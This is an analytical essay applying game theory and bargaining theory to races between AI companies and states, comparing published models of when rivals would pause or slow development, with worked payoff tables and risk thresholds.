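# Whether rational calculation can govern races and crises in AI development

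## What rational calculation can and cannot settle

In an AI race, each side gains by advancing AI faster than its rival, but faster progress raises a risk they all share. The racers may be companies that build the most advanced models or states that want their own industry to lead. In a crisis, people face the threat of a serious loss and must decide what to do before they can establish the facts. For instance, a model might do something dangerous, and people might have to respond before they know why.

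If a race endangers everyone in it, the racers have a selfish reason to slow down. That reason may not be enough, even if each racer calculates rationally, choosing the action with the best expected result for itself given its beliefs and the choices it expects from others. Game theorists and scholars of war have studied the general problem of whether self-interest can restrain rivals since about 1950. They have found, roughly, that it sometimes can, and that when it doesn't, the failure usually has a recognisable cause.

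Those failures come in two kinds. In the first, every side calculates correctly, yet all of them end up worse off than they needed to be. Better analysts or calmer leaders would not help; what the sides stand to gain, or what they can credibly promise, has to change. In the second, the conditions for calculating are missing because the facts are unavailable, time is too short, or the people in charge don't reason as the theory assumes. More time or a plan made in advance may then help much more than new incentives. A real race can suffer from both kinds at once.

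### Four games

A table is the simplest way to show how correct reasoning can go wrong. Two sides, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to race, which gives four outcomes. Each side ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's rank comes first in each cell. The rankings for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken follow Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), an essay on how states cooperate with no government above them.

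Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that does better whatever the other side does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, though both would have got 3 by holding back. That outcome is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes this as each side playing its best response to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player only has to know its own payoffs for the argument to hold. Neither side has misread its rival, so telling each more about the other's preferences would not change what either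 does.

Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who surround a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if one runs after a rabbit, that hunter eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In an AI race with this structure, racing is the better choice only if the other side races too, so neither side has a dominant strategy. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides show restraint and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do.

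Chicken:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A collision is the worst result for both, so each would swerve if sure that the other would not. In each of the two equilibria in the table, one side races and the other gives way. Each side wants the other to give way, so looking reckless can be an advantage. Oye notes that repeating the game may make this worse, since a driver may refuse to swerve today to frighten the other tomorrow.

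Deadlock, in a symmetric version:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In a deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so an agreement to hold back would not benefit both. An onlooker would find it hard to tell a deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race in both games. The games differ only in how the players rank mutual racing and mutual restraint, and mutual restraint never happens in either. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that people who see a conflict should suspect a deadlock before asking why the parties failed to cooperate. Which game fits an AI race depends on how the decision-makers rate winning, coming second and the danger they share.

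### Why a deal should exist

A table with two actions leaves out bargaining, which is central to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have been better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. Fearon asks why they don't settle, since they know this before they start. A deal could have given each side as much as it expected from war without the destruction, so expecting to gain more than they lost doesn't explain why they fought.

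Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability 0.8, and each side bears a cost of 0.1. War is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B. A prefers any share above 0.7 to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than 0.9, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

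Fearon's argument that some settlement is better for both sides than war rests on three assumptions. There is a true probability of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. The sides can divide the stakes finely enough for some split to fall within the range that both prefer to war.

The shared risk of disaster in an AI race has the same role as the losses from fighting in a war. If racing lowers the expected value of the future for both sides, there should be some slower course, with some division of the benefits, that both prefer. The analogy is imperfect because everyone knows that war brings losses, whereas people disagree about whether fast AI progress is dangerous at all. A side that sincerely puts the danger near zero sees almost no losses for a deal to prevent.

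Oye treats deadlock as common, while Fearon says scholars widely but wrongly assume that rational states can be deadlocked. Much of this disagreement comes from their models. Oye's players have two options each, while Fearon's can choose from a continuous range of settlements and add payments or concessions on other matters. An apparent deadlock over AI may therefore end once one side can offer the other something, such as a share of the technology, in return for going slower, but it will not end if either side sees no danger in racing.

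### What can still block the deal

Fearon concludes that two obstacles can keep rational states from a bargain they would both prefer. One is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. This is a case of incomplete information, in which at least one side does not know something that matters about another, such as its capabilities, aims or beliefs about risk.

In a version of the same dispute, A does not know whether fighting would cost B 0.02 or 0.18, and thinks the two equally likely. A can demand a share of 0.82, which B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.98 instead, B will give in if its cost is high and fight if its cost is low, and fighting leaves A with 0.7. The larger demand is worth 0.84 to A on average, slightly more than the safe 0.82, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of a war that the smaller demand would have avoided. Neither side has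 miscalculated. The figures are only illustrative, but the pattern is general. If A had been unable to put any odds on B's cost, it could not have calculated these averages at all.

Asking B would not help A, because B would name the low cost whichever was true. Fearon proves that in a simple model of this kind, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random, announcements that B can make without losing anything change neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something a bluffer would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops, and such actions can themselves bring war closer. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

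Rivals can also disagree about who is stronger. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not use it to persuade Russia, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength and explaining the plan would have ruined it. Fearon acknowledges that private information may not account for most such disagreements. If it did, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that the opponent was stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case in which they had. People with the same facts may reason differently about a complicated world, which would put the problem outside rational calculation.

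It is easy to overstate the role of ignorance in causing war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that in the standard models of private information, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. He contrasts this with Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain about whom they were dealing with and more convinced that they could not accommodate him, which made war more likely. Openness between AI rivals likewise removes one obstacle to a deal, but it can also reveal that one side cannot accommodate the other.

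That other obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit everyone, but at least one side would later gain by breaking it, and the others know this. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players could promise restraint, but each would do better by breaking the promise. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the truce, however well they understand each other.

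In the earlier dispute, the advantage of striking first can rule out every stable deal. Suppose A wins with probability 0.95 if it strikes first and 0.65 if B does. A will then refrain from attacking only if its share is above 0.85, and B only if A's share is below 0.75, so no split satisfies both. Both sides would still prefer any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 to the war they would get by attacking at the same moment, but under each of these splits at least one side would gain by striking first. An expected shift in power can also prevent a lasting deal, because a state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight early.

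An outside enforcer can soften a commitment problem, and so can the prospect of dealing with the same rival again, which lets each side punish cheating later. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Oye argues that repetition works only if the players expect further rounds on much the same terms, care about those rounds, and can tell cheating from compliance. Repetition doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who trusts wrongly does not get another round. How closely an AI race resembles their position depends on whether a lead can become permanent.

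Some writers add a further obstacle, stakes that can't be divided, and being first to a decisive technology seems to be an example. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could prevent a deal in principle but doubts that they matter much, since states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. Powell goes further and argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B draw lots for the prize, with A's chance at 0.8. The lottery is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, while war is worth 0.7 and 0.1, so both prefer the lottery. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might fight anyway. On this view, what looks like indivisibility is nearly always another commitment problem, because the two sides could agree on how to allocate the prize but can't guarantee that they will honor the result.

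### Time pressure, and how a crisis differs from a race

Time pressure means that the time left to act is shorter than the time it takes to gather evidence, decide or negotiate. The idea comes from the study of crises, where it is part of the definition, and is not on Fearon's list. Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, counted a situation as a crisis if it threatened the deciders' high-priority goals, left little time to act before the situation changed, and took them by surprise. The International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Crisis Management* (2014) keeps threat and urgency but replaces surprise with uncertainty. Uncertainty suits AI better, since an accident that people had predicted for years could still leave them unsure of its cause. Crises are not limited to governments. Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, apply much the same definition to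 financial meltdowns and factory explosions.

Hermann's cases show how little time leaders can have to decide. President Truman first met his advisers about the invasion of South Korea on a Sunday evening in June 1950 and committed ground troops early that Friday. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy took a week to order a blockade. He had to act before the missiles were ready to fire, because after that the United States could hardly remove them without risking a launch. Hermann hypothesized that under such conditions a few senior people decide, skip the usual procedures, rely on loose analogies and old opinions about who is hostile, and tend to do too much or too little. A bargain may well exist at that moment, but nobody has time to find it or to check that the other side means it.

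A race normally leaves more room for calculation than a crisis does. It resembles what Hermann called a deliberative situation, in which the threat is just as high but people saw it coming and have time to respond. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the Communist victory in China, the Truman administration spent the spring of 1950 arguing over a plan to rearm. That much time lets people weigh evidence and negotiate, but it also lets factions harden their positions. A race can still produce a crisis at any point, and preparation then matters a great deal. When Soviet forces cut the land routes to Berlin in June 1948, the American commander, General Clay, called for an airlift to begin the next day. He could move that fast because he had proposed an airlift in April and had done the calculating while there was still time.

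### Companies and states

Whether competitors in a race can rely on each other's promises depends on who they are. Companies usually have an authority above them that can enforce their promises, but states do not, which is the starting point of Oye's inquiry. Powell compares states to the parties in a contract dispute, who avoid the expense of a trial by agreeing to binding arbitration. Arbitration works only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. Two AI companies under one government could, in principle, escape a prisoner's dilemma by having the law bind both. Companies under rival governments have no common court, and a race between them gradually becomes a race between states.

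The result of a rational calculation also depends on whose interests count. Fearon treats states as single actors that bear their own losses, and he deliberately sets aside leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. AI companies are closer to the case he sets aside. They keep much of the profit from a faster pace but expose people who never joined the race to much of the risk, so a pace that suits every competitor may still be too fast for everyone else.

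Identifying the obstacles to a bargain does not make a disaster predictable. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Finding an obstacle in an AI race is still useful because it shows how things could go wrong and which remedies would not help.

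Analysis should start by identifying which game the rivals are playing, because a deadlock leaves no deal to protect and a stag hunt may need little more than reassurance. The next questions are whether companies would keep a promise to slow down and what rivals can find out about each other. For states, there is also the danger that the one falling behind attacks while it still can. The analysis should then compare the time available to respond with the time needed to decide. All of this depends on the people and AI models making the choices calculating more or less as the theory assumes, which needs checking too. These steps should come before choosing a remedy, whether rules for companies or agreements and crisis channels between states.

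## Working out which game an AI race is

The fact that companies and governments are competing to build more advanced AI doesn't show that hurrying benefits them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that going fast may not serve even the racers' own interests. Grace compares them to champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes may be for checkers. To know which game the racers are in, an analyst has to write down what each side would get from each outcome.

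What could help depends on which game the race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever races. Inspections may be enough in a stag hunt, but they would not help in a deadlock.

### A threshold for the risk of disaster

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty between the United States and China would be unstable. If both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, and each would be tempted to break the treaty first. The commentator Hunter Ash added in 2026 that deterrence can't work as it does with nuclear weapons, because a country can build a bomb without using it, but building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people,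 already amounts to using it. A side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless people put the chance of disaster "well north of 50%".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's blog post of August 2026, quotes both arguments and answers them with a small model. Winning the race with an AI under control is worth W, and losing to a rival whose AI is under control is worth −W. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both sides suffer a disaster worth −D. If neither side builds, both get 0. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so W and −W cancel out on average and only the risk of disaster remains. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's mirror them.

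| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0 | −(1−q)W − qD |
| A races | (1−q)W − qD | −qD |

If B races, A gains (1−q)W by racing too, however large D is. The type of game therefore depends on A's best choice when B restrains. Racing is better for A in that case if (1−q)W is greater than qD, which means q < W/(W+D). If q is below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if q is above it, the game is a stag hunt. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = 9), the threshold is 10%.

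| A's payoff | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| A races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| A restrains alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, A gains by racing if B holds back, and both sides end up at −0.45. At 20%, A would lose by racing alone and would race only if it expected B to race.

Ash's figure of 50% is right if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The disagreement is therefore more about the ratio of D to W than about logic. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats nine to one as conservative because a disaster would mean permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. One reader replied that the benefit of winning could be just as large, since the winner might shape the use of everything within humanity's reach. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and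 Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues instead that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. The first two claims mean that q is higher and W lower than those supporters think.

The game can become a deadlock if losing is less bad. If coming second costs only 0.5, perhaps because the winner's AI helps everyone a little, two racers each gain 0.25 on average when nothing goes wrong. With D at 9, both then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint whenever q is below about 2.7%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects the runner-up to do tolerably well is not making a mistake by racing, given those beliefs. A treaty would offer them nothing, and only evidence about the risk could change their choice.

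### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Both sides can still race in a stag hunt, because each may doubt that the other will hold back. In the example with q at 0.2, holding back leaves A better off by 1.0 if B also holds back and worse off by 0.8 if B races. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do so. In general, the required confidence is (1−q)W/(qD). Just above the threshold, at q = 0.11, A needs to be 90% sure that B will hold back, but at q = 0.5 it needs to be only 11% sure.

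In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the same point about what they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is the better choice if a side thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so even very imperfect inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

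They also argue that the prize and the danger rise together. A superintelligence worth racing for would have to overpower every other country's forces and AI systems. That would probably take an extremely fast jump in capabilities, leaving little time to develop ways to control the system. If so, nobody can assume a very large W together with a very small q. The argument is plausible, but it covers only races for outright military dominance. A company competing for next year's customers could be pursuing a modest prize at modest risk.

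### When restraint only means going slower

In the games so far, restraint means that nobody builds the dangerous system. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that will both try to build it and choose only how fast to go. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily, and they assume that exactly one of the two countries will develop it.

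Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount B. If both go at the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Both countries agree on all these numbers.

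Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from this, at a cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if the gain is smaller. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2.

| A country's payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
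|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

The value of second place matters here, although it didn't affect the threshold W/(W+D). One country will build AGI whatever happens, so each has a 50% chance of losing even if both are cautious. A wider gap between first and second place therefore makes accelerating more tempting.

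Abraham and colleagues then let the countries play round after round. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and until it arrives the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI. Call the return G when both keep to the baseline, and H for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < G − H.

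With c = 1 the bracket equals 1, and a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. In both cases caution has to be more profitable until AGI arrives, which is hard for companies whose customers want the newest model.

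The threat of punishment can sustain mutual caution under a weaker condition. Under a "grim trigger", both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI is remote enough, this works whenever both countries do better per round under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. But the countries must be able to detect a breach, and the threat weakens as AGI comes closer because fewer rounds remain for punishment.

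### A pause between unequal rivals

The RAND countries are evenly matched, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, who each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and in a winner-takes-all contest a safe loss is worth 0. If there is a disaster, both sides lose D. The risk of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing also makes a side more likely to win.

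For two evenly matched sides in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a small part, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for D. If D is below about 1.6, both sides race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each side pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

These figures make restraint much easier to justify than W/(W+D) does, since at a 15% risk that formula would favor restraint only if disaster were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The difference arises mainly because a mutual pause in this model still ends with one side owning a safe superintelligence, so each side keeps an even chance of winning. A side that pauses alone still wins about 18% of the time. Most people who call for a moratorium have something stricter in mind, and the lower tipping points overstate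 the case for that.

Luck also matters. When Roussel and colleagues double the parameter they call technological uncertainty, the tipping points for evenly matched sides fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They interpret the parameter as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one side always wins in their equations, so the parameter measures how much the winner is determined by luck rather than speed.

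The outcome is different when one rival is far ahead, for example when the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. For D between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner then pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Reassuring the laggard would not help, since it wants to race even when it is sure that the frontrunner has paused.

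This gives some support to another of Aschenbrenner's arguments for racing. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead", part of which it could use for safety at the critical moment, and then to negotiate from strength. In the model, a big lead does make caution easier. The frontrunner pauses against a racing laggard once D passes 1.4, whereas evenly matched sides pause only once it passes 8.9. But a country has to race to get the lead, and if its rival keeps up, the two end up level, where the pressure to race is strongest.

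Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the leader would have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence stays under control. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the lead would last, since spies could steal a finished model and save the rival years of work. The idea of a healthy lead is sound for a country that already has one and can protect it, but it is a weak reason to start a close race.

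### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the much bleaker result that making the disaster worse does not slow the race. Each of two players decides whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. With a winner-takes-all prize W, a chance q of a disaster that does harm D, and an investment I, the leader gets (1−q)W − qD − I and the follower gets −qD. Both payoffs include −qD because the leader's disaster kills the follower too. That term cancels when a player compares the two options, so leading is better whenever (1−q)W is greater than I.

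With W = 1, D = 9, q = 0.2 and I = 0.1, the leader expects −1.1 and the follower −1.8, so a rational player deploys even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 99, the leader expects −19.1 and the follower −19.8, so leading is still better by 0.7. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In the example it runs from 0.125, above which leading beats following, to 2.375, above which the leader expects a gain from deploying. When D is 99, the upper end rises to about 24.9, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. According to a Lowy Institute article on the argument, governments see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a danger that everyone shares.

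The cancellation is correct, and it also occurs in other models. D drops out of the game with the threshold W/(W+D) when B races, and c drops out of the RAND game when the rival accelerates. Tan's model differs by leaving out the column in which the rival does not accelerate. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each player assumes the rival will accelerate.

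Suppose both sides get 0 if neither deploys. In the example, deploying first would then bring −1.1, so a player confident of its rival's restraint would hold back. The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt in which neither player expects the other to hold back. If I is negligible, the region's upper edge is the line q = W/(W+D). Tan describes the states in this region as doomed to race, but mutual restraint would be stable if each could rely on the other to hold back.

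The models therefore differ mostly on whether a rival might still hold back, and the evidence on that is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a country in a decisive race. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues report an argument from the American Enterprise Institute, which cited a roadmap towards superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, with over $53 billion in investment. A company's plan doesn't settle what a state will do, but worried officials can cite it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

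The cancellation also requires that the second project add no danger of its own. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same assumption, that the first superintelligence would block or defeat any later one. Suppose instead that both projects produce a superintelligence, and that each superintelligence independently goes wrong with probability 0.2. The chance of disaster is 36% if both race and 20% if only one does. With W = 1 and D = 9, A gets −3.24 by joining the race and −2.6 by staying out, so it should stay out even if B races.

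Tan predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race. In the other models it could, if it pushed people's estimates of q or D past a threshold. To address the gap between leader and follower, Tan proposes either making the leader post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or sharing the prize. In the example, the collateral would have to be 18, twice one side's loss from the disaster, or the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize.

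### Whose numbers go into the table

Which game an AI race is depends on q, and informed people's estimates differ enough to imply different games. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. Roussel and colleagues put median forecasts of extinction at around 5%, but cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. If D is nine times W, the threshold falls in the middle of this range. The people who know most about a new model also tend to work for the company that wants to sell it.

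The models depend on the extra risk that racing adds, but survey respondents estimate the risk from AI in general. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace listed how much safety a slower pace adds among the things that distinguish AI from a classic arms race. If mutual restraint in the example with q = 0.2 only postpones superintelligence and leaves a 15% risk of disaster, it is worth −1.35 instead of 0. That is worse than the −1.0 from racing alone, so the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, although nobody's estimate of the danger of racing has changed. Pessimists who think that safety work achieves little may thus have less reason to slow down than moderates who think it works.

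Rivals may also hold different estimates. If A puts q at 0.05 and B puts it at 0.2, A wants to race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but if B knows A's estimate, it expects A to race and so races too, even though both would prefer mutual restraint by their own estimates. One confident player is enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt, so evidence that changes the less worried side's mind is more useful than evidence that further alarms the other.

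The pressure to race grows if each side thinks it is the careful one. Tan calls the result a saviour premium. Suppose a developer puts the loss from a disaster at D = 9, and believes that its own AI has a 20% chance of causing one and its rival's a 30% chance. It would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it expects −1.9 from leading and −2.7 from following. The loss from disaster no longer cancels out when the developer compares the two, so the more it fears disaster, the more it hurries. Two developers can both reason this way, although at least one of them is wrong to think its AI is safer.

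The person deciding may also value the outcomes differently from everyone else. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control, and who believe that China will build it with 20% probability if they don't. If the officials think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, building is the better choice for them. But for humanity as a whole, if a Chinese project would be equally risky, American restraint is better because it leaves a 2% chance of extinction instead of 10%.

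Officials may well think like this. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. A horror of losing makes trust harder, though it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the value of losing is not part of W/(W+D). With q at 0.2, an official who rates defeat at −9 instead of −1 needs to be 80% sure of the rival's restraint, up from 44%. This higher threshold is probably the best argument for Aschenbrenner's worry about treaties.

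Personal gain raises the threshold. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that fast progress could let someone in power live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age, which would make W very large. A citizen who would get a tenth of the leader's benefit (W = 0.1) and suffer the same disaster has a threshold of about 1%. At a 5% risk, the leader is in a prisoner's dilemma, while the citizen would not want the country to race even if its rival held back.

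### More than two racers

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. In a stag hunt, cooperation works only if everyone holds back. Suppose A is 90% sure that each rival will hold back, independently of the others, and that one defector does as much harm as in the two-player game. A should then hold back only if the chance that all its rivals will do so is at least 44%. That chance is 90% with one rival but falls to 43% with eight, at which point A should race.

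Honest mistakes also become more dangerous as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. Rendall and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone. Tan finds that the cancellation persists with any number of players. Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to leave less room for a moratorium, as an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests.

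For now, the two-player models are less unrealistic than they would seem from counting AI projects. Roussel and colleagues defend theirs by arguing that very few states have the computing power and talent to compete, so a deal between two governments could cover most of the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect this to change as better algorithms let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The table should therefore include every player that could reach the dangerous capability while the agreement lasts.

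Each of those players is also made up of many actors. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government works on a four-year electoral cycle, which may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. Where governments don't set the pace, each company plays its own game, with payoffs that depend on its investors and customers. Two states in a stag hunt may therefore contain companies that are in a prisoner's dilemma.

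## Testing whether companies would keep a promise to slow down

Outsiders can believe a company's promise to slow down if someone can force the company to keep it, or if the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. AI companies have mostly made such promises when nobody could enforce them, so it matters whether keeping them is in the companies' own interest.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would hold AI development to a speed that safety work can keep up with, without any government forcing them to. They call this restraint "pacing."

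### When restraint enforces itself

In the model, each of the two firms chooses at every moment how fast to advance its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which covers both alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the level of safety. Once the frontier passes that level, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rises or stays the same as the frontier pulls further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

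A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter. If both firms pace along the safety line, their profits grow at 0.5 and there is no hazard, so each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 for every unit of profit it starts with. If both race from the safety line, profits grow at 1, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so the future is worth 1/(3 − 1 + h). The effective hazard, h, is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual, rising hazard does.

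Two cutoffs determine which outcomes are equilibria. The lower one is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example, the growth both firms give up by pacing together. The upper one is (1 − g)α, or 1.0, the growth one firm gives up by slowing to speed g while its rival does not slow down. Fudenberg and Koh prove that below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not; between the cutoffs, both are equilibria; and above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

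The table applies this to three effective hazards. The last two columns describe a leader that starts on the safety line with a small lead of 0.1 and slows to speed 0.5 until its racing rival catches up.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
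| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At 0.3, the firms are in something like a deadlock. They do better if both race than if both pace, and either firm can secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to pace forever would fail because neither firm would want to keep it.

At 0.9, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Suppose the leader slows and its rival races regardless. The rival closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. The leader is safe during that time, but its profit does not change because its gain from its own progress (2 × 0.5) equals its loss from its rival's (1 × 1). Both then race from the safety line, as they could have done at the start. The leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. A firm that is level with its rival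 does even worse by slowing alone, because the rival then sets the frontier and the danger does not fall.

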